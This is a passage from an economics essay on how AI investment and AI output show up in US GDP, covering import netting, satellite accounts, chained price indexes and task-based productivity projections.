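Axios gives their results for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports, and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points out of growth of 2.1%, with net computer imports subtracting 0.45. Axios's wording implies that the 0.73 is already net of those imports, so the investment alone would have contributed about 1.2 points. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) cites a net figure of 0.63 points from the same research, out of growth of 1.6%. The difference probably comes from a revision to the official data. In both versions, AI investment net of imports accounted for somewhat more than a third of growth that quarter, after contributing almost nothing the quarter before.

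BEA put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in August, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and at 2.2% a month later, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, avoids some of this noise in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* by comparing the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Knightley tried three definitions of AI investment. Information processing equipment, software and data centres together accounted for 50% of the year's growth. Counting only computers, peripherals and software gave 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered that to 36%. The net share had averaged 37% over four quarters, so it was far steadier than the quarterly estimates.

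BEA's second estimate raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI buildout and software had lifted. But the software part came mainly from new price data, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A lower deflator turns the same spending into a larger quantity of software, so some of the additional growth did not come from companies spending more.

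The economist Menzie Chinn redid the import calculation two days after the revision, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. BEA had revised both upwards, and their contributions were about equal in size, so they roughly cancelled out. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, according to the advance figures in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

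AI investment's net contribution in that quarter was probably above zero. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is American output. Inventories may matter even more. An imported chip still in a warehouse counts in imports and inventories, but not yet in computer investment. Subtracting it from computer investment therefore understates AI's contribution in the quarter it arrives and overstates it in the quarter it is installed. In the advance estimate, increases in inventories made the big difference from the quarter before, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The accounts don't show how much of the increase was AI hardware.

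### What the categories contain

National accounts have no line for AI, so these estimates all rely on proxies. "Information processing equipment" includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Software investment is about three times as large as investment in computers and includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI. The power facilities in the Fed estimate also supply ordinary factories. Company accounts have the same problem. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment were only about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses.

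Knightley accepts that the categories are too broad but assumes that AI explains most of their growth. The assumption has some basis, because contributions to growth depend on changes in spending. If companies spend the same amount on payroll software every year, that spending adds nothing to growth and doesn't distort the estimate. But software spending was rising long before ChatGPT, and some of the increase since then would have happened without AI.

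A better method is to project the old spending trend and count only the spending above it. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* does this for data centres, computers and communications equipment, using the trend from 2011 to 2022. It finds that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2% to 0.3% larger than if this spending had stayed on trend. This figure is for the level of GDP after more than two years of the boom, so it isn't comparable with Furman's 1.5 points of annual growth. Soto and colleagues point out that the method also gets weaker with time, because there are more reasons to doubt that the old trend would have continued.

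Because growth figures count changes in spending, AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If it rises from $300 billion to $500 billion in a year, it contributes $200 billion to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it stays at $500 billion the next year, it contributes nothing, even though companies are building as many data centres as the year before.

### What would have happened otherwise

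All these contributions are accounting figures, which don't measure how much growth the AI boom caused. That depends on what people would have done with the money, workers and electricity without the boom. When Furman presented his 92% figure, he said he thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown faster, perhaps by enough to replace about half of AI's contribution. The boom's effect is not simply half of 92%, because companies would also have imported fewer servers without it. The Bank of Italy's net figures for the same six months average 0.45 points. If other sectors would have made up half of that, the boom caused a little over 0.2 points of growth.

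There is some evidence that AI crowded out other investment. Knightley finds that business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier in six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and thinks technology spending "cannibalised" it. The timing fits, but other things happened in those quarters too, including the end of a boom in government-subsidised chip factories. Housing investment has also been falling, which Boston 25 News blames on high mortgage rates. Data centres may have raised those rates a little by adding to demand for credit and construction workers, but in 2026 the Federal Reserve was mostly fighting the inflation that followed the outbreak of war with Iran.

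Other effects make the estimate too low. The electricians who wire a data centre spend their wages on other things, which raises output further if there are idle workers to produce them. Chinn notes that the size of the effect depends on how much of the investment is domestic, since money paid for a foreign server mostly supports jobs abroad.

Rising share prices also make people spend more. Knightley starts from the $33 trillion increase in American households' financial assets since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each additional dollar, he gets about $500 billion of extra consumption over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year, which is 0.44% of GDP. This attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI, which surely overstates AI's share. But economists usually treat a figure like the 1.5 cents as spending per year, in which case the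 extra consumption would by now have reached $500 billion a year, or about 1.5% of GDP. The estimates are so uncertain that the wealth effect could easily be larger than the net contribution of the data centres. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026), which counts "various channels", puts the total boost to US GDP in 2025 at 0.4 points.

### Building AI and using it

A data centre enters GDP when the company pays for it. It would contribute the same $25 or $100 even if nobody ever found a use for the models running in it. The benefits of using AI appear separately, if at all, in sales of AI services and in the productivity of the firms that buy them. So neither Goldman's "basically zero" nor Furman's 92% measures how useful AI is.

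For the same reason, none of these estimates can show how close AI is to adding $5 trillion a year to world output. Even the St. Louis Fed's 0.97 points, sustained for a year, would be only about $300 billion of American GDP, and that money is part of the cost of AI. Fogel had to separate costs from benefits in the same way for the railways. He estimated what the country saved on freight, which he could not have learned from what railway companies spent on laying track.

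## The AI sector measured as an economy of its own

National accounts sort production by industry and by product, and AI is spread over several of each. Its output therefore can't be looked up the way Fogel could look up how much freight American railways carried, since railway companies formed an industry and kept records. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) places American AI production mainly under manufacturing (which includes chips), information (which includes software publishing), and professional and business services (which includes research and data services).

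### Why the accounts have no AI sector

All three economists work at the BEA, whose supply and use tables list what every industry makes and buys. The tables have thousands of product categories, but none contains only AI. The level of detail varies, with three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking listed separately and all engineering services grouped together.

A separate category would not make AI visible in GDP, because most AI services are intermediate inputs and net out. Much AI also reaches customers inside older products such as office software. Coyle and Poquiz think the deflator should ideally treat the added AI as an improvement in quality. Even a perfect deflator would only raise the real output of office software, and would not show that an insurance company had started using AI.

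The standard way to measure an activity that cuts across industries is a satellite account, a separate set of tables that applies the rules of the national accounts to one slice of the economy. The BEA has used satellite accounts to estimate that the marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%. To build one, its economists choose the relevant product categories, estimate what share of each belongs to the activity, and then use supply-use tables to work out the activity's value added and employment.

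Estimating the shares is hardest for AI. Highfill and colleagues find that trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. For software, they suggest using the wages of data scientists, database architects and similar occupations as a guide. If these workers earned 8% of the wages in software publishing, statisticians might assign 8% of the category to AI, although some of these workers do unrelated work. In 2019 a National Science Foundation survey found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research, but later surveys have not asked about it consistently. Private data could fill some of these gaps, while new government surveys would take many years.

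The BEA has stopped producing its digital economy account, according to the American Statistical Association's *Bureau of Economic Analysis*. It now lists data centres separately in its detailed investment tables, a change it announced in September 2025 (BEA, 2025). Official statistics therefore show what companies spend on data centre buildings, including those that house ordinary cloud computing, but not what the AI inside them produces.

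### The 2025 accounting standard

The 2025 System of National Accounts is the first overhaul of the international standard since 2008, as Klyuev and Tebrake note in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*. The new standard makes AI an "of which" item under computer software, according to Strassner in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. A country that reports $400 billion of software investment, for example, would also report how much of that was AI. Data and databases become a separate asset.

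The standard values purchased AI at its market price and AI developed in-house at its development cost. Cost is a poor guide to the value of a technology that is getting cheaper to make. Suppose one company trains a model for $1 billion, and a year later another uses better methods to train an equally good one for $350 million. The accounts would value the second model at about a third as much as the first unless a price index corrected for the better methods.

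Some countries may struggle to fill in the new line. A United Nations summary of the consultation on the proposal records doubts about whether statisticians could find separate data for software, AI, data and databases. The United States still follows the 2008 edition, according to the economist Santiago Calderón (2026), who has worked out how the BEA could count data as an asset when companies collect it for their own use. Santiago Calderón estimates that this change alone would have raised average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

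The new line covers only AI that companies own, so Coyle and Poquiz concentrate on the AI services that companies buy. They propose that agencies start with administrative and transaction records, which could show which industries pay for AI and how much. Agencies would also ask the large suppliers what their customers use it for. Coyle and Poquiz also want regular data on tasks and on how people spend their time at work, because a job can change greatly while its title stays the same. For example, a newspaper might let AI draft its routine articles and keep a few editors to check them. Employment statistics would show fewer reporters, but not that the editors' work had changed.

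Payment records would be the most useful of these for measuring output, because they could go straight into the supply and use tables. Data on time would show how many hours AI saves but not what people produce in those hours. Statisticians often value public services at the cost of their inputs, so measured output may fall if a tax office uses AI to do the same work with fewer staff.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a faster indicator, an index of the tokens (fragments of words) that AI models process. AI companies already count these tokens and could report the totals by industry and region. The index would show where AI use is growing, long before any revision of the accounts. It would not measure the value of that use, because a token counts the same whether it is part of a medical diagnosis or a joke.

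### The AI island

In May 2026, without waiting for official data, Korinek and McKelvey published an estimate of the whole US AI sector that starts from the electricity it uses. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, discloses that he also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter, Import AI, that Korinek did most of the research before joining and all of it outside his work there. Anthropic has an interest in how large and fast-growing the AI economy looks, but Korinek and McKelvey state their assumptions openly enough for others to change them.

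The estimate begins with projections of how much power AI data centres use. Korinek and McKelvey combine these with data on which chips the centres contain and how much power each type draws to calculate how many hours each type ran. They then multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rental price. For example, if running one chip for an hour takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, then a data centre that uses 1.5 million kilowatt-hours has provided a million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that computing is valued at $2 million, even if the company owns its chips.

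By this method, US spending on AI computing rose from $36.9 billion in 2023 to $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The economists assume that the rent of each type of chip stays constant over time, so the estimate overstates the growth in spending if older chips became cheaper to rent when newer ones arrived. They also made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales. In that estimate, spending grew by 291% in 2024, twice the American rate, but they consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for geography.

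The computing goes either to training and research or to inference, which means running finished models for users. AI companies rarely reveal the proportions, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split, based on anecdotal evidence.

To get from computing to AI GDP, they imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island with no people. Anything supplied by human workers or ordinary industry, such as engineers' labour or electricity, is an import. AI services sold to people and businesses are exports, and training new models is investment. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Buying chips doesn't change the total, because their price is added as investment and subtracted as an import, as with imported servers in US GDP.

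| Component of AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training computing | +109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | +164.4 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The total is about 0.8% of US GDP, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It does not depend much on the equal split. AI GDP would be $233 billion if training took 70% of the computing and $268 billion if it took 30%.

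The revenue figure is more doubtful because Korinek and McKelvey estimate it by assuming that AI services bring in 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. Actual sales were probably much lower, given that Anthropic's revenue was only $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when the market was already larger. The estimate also gives free chatbots the same revenue per unit of computing as paid ones. Korinek and McKelvey see this as an advantage because ordinary revenue figures leave out free services, but it means that AI GDP mixes payments with imputed values. Without any markup, the total would be $196 billion.

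Like ordinary GDP, AI GDP doesn't subtract the value equipment loses as it ages, and AI chips lose value quickly. Much of the $219 billion of computing therefore covers the cost of chips from off the island. Korinek and McKelvey describe AI GDP as AI's contribution to the overall economy, but in the terms used earlier it is value added, not a counterfactual contribution.

### Adjusting for quality

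In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% a year. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% a year. Almost all of the difference comes from the price index for inference.

That index uses prices collected by Demirer, Fradkin and other economists from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among models from many companies. They sorted the models into tiers by test scores and recorded each tier's lowest price per million tokens every week. Korinek and McKelvey follow each tier from one month to the next and average the price changes. When a more capable tier appears, they wait a month before including it, so that its high starting price doesn't look like inflation.

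The resulting price per token, at a fixed level of capability, falls by about 97% a year, to one thirty-fifth of what it was. But models have also become wordier, and their answers to test questions have grown about 2.2 times longer each year. The price of an answer therefore falls by less than the price of a token:

35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

A dollar buys about 16 times as much inference as it did a year earlier. Spending on inference rose 2.45-fold in 2024, so the quantity rose

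2.45 × 16 ≈ 39-fold

The result for 2025 is almost the same. For training, the economists use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with growth in computing capacity, this makes the quantity of training rise about ninefold a year. Inference and training together grew nearly 24-fold a year.

These two price indexes imply much faster progress in inference than in training. Computing capacity for inference roughly tripled each year, so a 39-fold rise in output means each unit of computing produced about 12 times as much as the year before. In training, each unit produced about three times as much. Inference may really have improved faster, since companies have learned to serve small models that perform as well as older large ones. Still, if inference had improved at the same rate as training, its output would have grown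 about ninefold a year.

The adjustment for answer length matters nearly as much. Without it, inference would have grown 86-fold, and if answers had grown five times longer each year, it would have grown 17-fold. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) decided not to publish a token price series. They point out that a better model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for the same task, and that large customers may not pay the advertised prices.

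Changes in profit margins could also distort the result. Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing but take the price index from what customers pay. If AI companies cut prices by accepting lower margins, the index would fall even though each unit of computing produced no more than before, and the method would record growth that hadn't happened. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed roughly constant but acknowledge that they know little about them.

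### A $31 trillion sector

Adjusted for quality, AI GDP in 2025 was $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about the size of the whole US economy. In current dollars, the same output was under 1% of that economy. The figures differ because the first is roughly what the 2025 output would have cost at 2023 prices, and the paper's price index for AI fell by more than 99% in those two years.

Nobody would have bought today's volume of AI output at earlier prices. Suppose a lawyer in 2023 pays $10 each for AI summaries of her ten most important contracts. By 2025 a summary costs 8 cents, and she has all 1,000 of her contracts summarised. Her spending has fallen from $100 to $80, but at the 2023 price her summaries would cost $10,000. She would never have paid $10 for most of them. Valuing them all at $10 treats the least useful summary as if it were worth as much as the most useful.

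John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) uses an example to show how much measured growth can depend on the choice of prices. An economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, and each unit costs $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, total output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, because the cheaper brass becomes, the less its growth adds to the total.

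The BEA compromises between the two. Like Korinek and McKelvey, it uses the Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones:

Fisher growth factor = √(growth factor at old prices × growth factor at new prices)

In Wentworth's example, this gives √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02, so output has roughly doubled. For longer periods, statisticians calculate such a factor for each pair of neighbouring years or quarters and multiply these factors to get a chained index. The BEA switched to chaining in 1996. A comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean* quotes the agency's explanation that growth estimates had depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of base year, and that the fall in computer prices had made the problem urgent.

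A chained index gives only growth rates. To express it in dollars, statisticians pick a reference year and scale the index to match that year's spending. The reference year doesn't affect growth, but for AI it has a huge effect on the level:

| AI GDP | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1,132 billion | $31,213 billion |
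| 2025 dollars | $0.3 billion | $9 billion | $251 billion |

The last row takes the growth rates of Korinek and McKelvey and uses 2025 as the reference year. The AI sector of 2025 then returns to $251 billion, and that of 2023 shrinks to about $340 million. No fact about AI has changed between the second row and the third. For this reason, economists should not compare the $31.2 trillion with US GDP, or with Davidson's $5 trillion. (The BEA's own chained dollars still use 2017 as the reference year, according to BEA (2026), and they have the same problem, though it is small for goods whose prices change slowly.)

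Wentworth still thinks old prices are useful. Official figures show US real GDP growing about sixfold since 1960. He guesses that the equivalent of a laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it. On that guess, output measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds. He doesn't claim that people are hundreds of times better off. He thinks valuing today's output at old prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from the past, and valuing future output at today's prices shows how strange the future would look to us.

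The economist Philip Trammell disagrees. If someone found a way next year to make caviar very cheaply, and someone else built a car that ran on it, drivers would burn large amounts of caviar. GDP measured at this year's prices might then grow enormously, although the world would look much the same. A good's high past price shows that it used to be scarce, not that a large quantity of it would change anyone's life.

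Another reply to Wentworth explains that real GDP works for small changes in quantity, because a price reflects what buyers would pay for a little more of a good. Prices are a much less reliable measure of the value of large changes, because each extra unit is usually worth less as people get more of the good. Chaining helps by breaking a large change into smaller ones, but annual links are still very long for a product whose price falls 16-fold in a year.

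### From better inputs to national output

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound on how much their quality adjustment could add to US real GDP: 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The bound assumes that every improvement in AI services passes fully into the goods and services that AI's customers sell. If a software firm used AI that was ten times better by the index, its products would have to improve by as much as if it had bought ten times as much AI. Otherwise, some of the improvement would not reach the final customer.

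A Fisher index of US output with annual links gives similar figures. On the paper's assumptions, revenue from AI services was $68 billion in 2024, about 0.23% of US GDP. The 39-fold rise in quantity in 2025 would have added almost 9 percentage points to US growth at 2024 prices, but only about half a point at 2025 prices. The Fisher index averages these to about 4.5 points. If the same change happened evenly over the year, an index linked every month would give only about 1.4 points. So the upper bound may depend as much on how often the index is linked as on AI.

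The authors do not think the mismeasurement is large enough yet to change the headline growth figures materially, and they do not claim that the official figures were wrong by anything like 4 points.

Their main reservation about the quality adjustment is that it relies on test scores. A model that answers more questions correctly may be no more useful to a business whose old model already did the job. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes this objection in terms of demand. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and less beyond it, so a twentyfold rise in the quality-adjusted quantity of AI doesn't make AI twenty times as valuable to its users.

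Matching prices within tiers partly answers this objection. Suppose that on the same day the best model costs ten times as much per token as an older one, and businesses buy both. Then some customers apparently think the better model is worth ten times as much to them, and the index can rely on a market price. But others use the best model for tasks that the older one could do, as Korinek and McKelvey concede. And as the price falls, people will find more uses that are barely worth the trouble, like the lawyer's thousandth summary.

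A reader of Import AI objected to the whole exercise, asking what value AI adds that consumption, investment, government spending and net exports do not already include. In current dollars, they already include all of it, as long as somebody pays for the final product. If AI makes a law firm's advice better and clients pay more for it, GDP includes the extra spending. The disagreement is only about real GDP, which depends on the deflator.

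### Computers and chips

Statisticians have measured rapidly falling prices before. The US consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to Conversable Economist. Most people's spending on computers did not fall that much, because they bought better machines. The index estimates what it would have cost in 2018 to buy a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model. It does this with hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates how much each one adds to the price.

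Computer prices fell by an average of about 10% a year. Korinek and McKelvey say that even falls of 20% to 30% are outliers in official statistics, while their price index for inference falls by 94% a year. Coyle and Poquiz argue that hedonic adjustment is also harder for AI, because it works best for products such as cars, whose characteristics are easy to observe and fairly stable.

Semiconductors are the closest precedent. For decades, each generation of chips did far more per dollar than the last, and the industry's quality-adjusted output grew enormously. Its share of GDP stayed modest because prices fell almost as fast as quantities rose. Official deflators missed part of the price decline, so they understated real output. Similarly, the amount of AI computing could multiply for years while the AI sector remained a small part of the economy.

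The precedent also suggests that unmeasured quality improvements did not hide a boom in the wider economy. When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, economists asked whether statistics were failing to capture the benefits of the internet and digital technology. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion for the past but doubt that it will hold for AI. A faster chip is useful only insofar as people find uses for it, which limited how much the statistics could miss. That limit may not apply if AI can eventually do the work without people.

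If AI systems could replace workers, buyers would compare the price of AI with a worker's wages instead of with the price of last year's model. A system that could replace an accountant would be worth a large part of an accountant's salary. Its price might therefore stop falling, and growth in AI capacity would show up in current-dollar output as well as in quality-adjusted quantities. But competition could still push the price far below the salary if many companies offered equally good systems and had enough chips to run them.

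The price of computing was rising in 2026. Korinek and McKelvey mention this and the rapid growth in business use of tools such as Claude Code as reasons why AI revenue might keep up with AI output better than before. A shortage of chips or memory would also raise the price of computing, so the increase does not show that AI has begun to replace workers on a large scale. Korean export prices for semiconductors and memory chips, which the Federal Reserve economists publish alongside their note, may help identify shortages.

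More expensive computing does not necessarily make AI more expensive. If the rent for a chip rose by 20% in a year while better methods cut the computing needed for a task by two-thirds, the cost of computing for the task would still fall by 60%. But the AI GDP method would not capture the rise in rents, because it gives each type of chip the same rent in every year. It would therefore underestimate current-dollar spending while rising prices were making the AI sector a larger part of the economy.

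## Projecting productivity gains from the tasks AI can do

Economists usually project the productivity gains from using AI by starting with individual tasks. They estimate how much time AI saves on each task and how much of the economy consists of such work. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used this method and estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7% over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula and got almost 7%.

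### Hulten's theorem

Both projections rest on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the saving multiplied by the activity's sales as a share of GDP:

growth of TFP ≈ (sales of the activity / GDP) × percentage cost saving

In the earlier example of a country with three firms, the AI company sells $60 of services and GDP is $190. If the company learns to produce the same services with 1% fewer inputs, it frees $0.60 worth of labour, equipment and electricity, which is 0.32% of GDP. We can calculate this without knowing how the software firm uses the services.

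The theorem holds for small changes in an efficient economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. In an efficient economy, prices equal costs and every worker is already in the job where she produces most. If AI takes over one of her tasks, she can use the freed time to produce about as much elsewhere as her old employer paid her for it, so the wages saved measure the extra output. They don't measure it if she stays unemployed, and they measure it poorly where firms have market power, because prices there exceed costs.

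GDP rises by more than TFP, because higher TFP makes investment more profitable and companies add capital. If capital eventually grows at the same rate as output and workers receive 60% of income, the gain in GDP is roughly the gain in TFP divided by 0.6.

### Two sets of inputs

The formula that Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel share is

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × labour's share of costs × average saving on labour

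Labour's share appears because AI that speeds up an office worker does not reduce the rent on the office. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two groups of inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
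| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

The share of exposed tasks accounts for more of the gap than any other input. Raising only that share from 20% to 60% triples Acemoglu's result to 2.0%. Changing only the share of tasks where AI is worth its cost gives 1.4%, and changing only the saving gives 1.0%.

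Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. The 60% comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues of the abilities jobs require. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and assume the two are similar. They also cite another task-based study, which found 18.5%, so their higher figure depends on a single study with a different method. With 20% exposure and their other inputs, the gain would be 2.3%.

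Still, 20% may be too low for a ten-year projection. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 20%, 30% and 50% of tasks in its three scenarios for 2030, all within the range of Eloundou's ratings.

Of Acemoglu's assumptions, the 23% has held up worst. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at 2024 costs US firms would profit from automating only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu applied this share to AI in general and kept it constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about 50% on the same study's projections. Korinek and McKelvey's price index for running language models fell by 94% a year. The staff time and new software needed to install AI have not become cheaper nearly as fast, but a constant 23% now looks hard to defend.

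Firms can also take years to adopt a profitable use of AI. Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues show that only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms used it on few of their tasks. The paper therefore assumes that in mid-2026 workers and firms used AI for 10% of the work in affected tasks. It puts these tasks at 14% of all work, labour's share of income at 60%, and the cost saving at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms (26% to 36%). Multiplying these four numbers gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38%, or roughly $80 billion to $125 billion a year for the United States. This is a rough estimate of AI's counterfactual contribution so far, before counting any extra capital.

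The two ten-year projections fall on opposite sides of Davidson's $5 trillion threshold. They imply that AI raises GDP by about 1.1% and 11.4% once capital has adjusted. If the whole world saw the same percentage gains, they would be worth $1.4 trillion and $14 trillion a year at 2026 output. The true global figures would probably be lower, since poorer countries have less office work.

### Where the savings come from

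Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results, a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain among customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a 56% gain from a programming experiment and replaced the 14% with 25%, the gain the service staff reached after about three months. These changes raise the average to about 40%.

These numbers measure different things. A 40% cut in working time saves 40% of the wages for a task, but a 25% rise in output per hour saves 20%, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. Converting the service result this way lowers the average only slightly, to 39%.

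*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes the writing experiment, in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated people tasks typical of their occupations and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. In the programming experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues had a random half of the programmers use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the customer service staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so their study was not a randomised trial.

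Two trials from 2025 tested AI on programmers' normal work. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited experienced open-source developers and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
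| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | short writing tasks | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers | building a simple web server | 56% less time |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | about 5,200 service staff | customer chats | about 14% more problems solved per hour |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | their normal work | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR | 16 developers | 246 tasks in their own projects | 19% more time |

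The developers in METR's study expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they often already knew what to write. They also spent some of their time checking and correcting what the AI produced. Sixteen people are too few to represent programmers in general, but the result shows that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them.

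Newer tools have surpassed the ones in these trials. METR's developers mostly used models from early 2025, and the two Copilot trials tested a tool that completed code as people typed, not one that carries out whole jobs. METR began a new trial in August 2025. In early results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers declined to take part or left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. That probably made the time savings look too small.

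Economists have not raised the savings they assume as models have improved. Korinek and colleagues use 26% to 36% for mid-2026, compared with Acemoglu's 27% and Aghion and Bunel's 40%. A larger projection would come mostly from assuming higher exposure and adoption.

### Estimates from usage logs

AI companies can observe far more tasks than any experiment could cover. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken with and without its help. By those estimates, the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Similar savings across the US economy could raise annual labour productivity growth by up to 1.8 percentage points for a decade, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World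 Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

The 1.8 points convert to about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year (1.8 × 0.6), well above Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Anthropic's projection with Acemoglu's and notes that both rely on Hulten's theorem.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits when customers believe that Claude saves time. The method also has weaknesses unrelated to who uses it. People bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to do well. The logs don't record how long they spend checking the answer after the conversation ends, or whether they discard it. Nobody timed the same people doing the same work without Claude.

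Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from the Anthropic Institute, use much smaller savings. An 80% cut in time makes a task five times as fast, a gain of 1.6 in logarithms, and their starting values are about a quarter of that. Peter McCrory worked on both papers, so even someone who worked on the 80% figure doesn't treat it as the saving across all work with AI. Anthropic later lowered its 1.8 points to about 1.0 to account for tasks that Claude fails to complete, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a summary by the AI consultancy gend.co.

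### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. With larger savings, the productivity gain depends on how people respond when some tasks become cheaper. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as when every contract requires one draft and one meeting. If σ is 1, people buy so much more of a cheaper task that they spend the same on it as before.

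Suppose that tasks with a share s of all costs now cost a fraction c of what they did. If labour and capital are treated as a single input, the cost of producing a unit of output falls from 1 to

P = (1 − s + s·c^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

or to c^s when σ is 1. The TFP gain is 1/P − 1. On Aghion and Bunel's inputs, s is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.57, or 17.1%. The table gives the TFP gain for their 40% saving and for the 80% saving from the usage logs:

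| | 40% saving | 80% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's theorem | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| σ = 0 | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| σ = 0.5 | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| σ = 1 | 9.1% | 31.7% |

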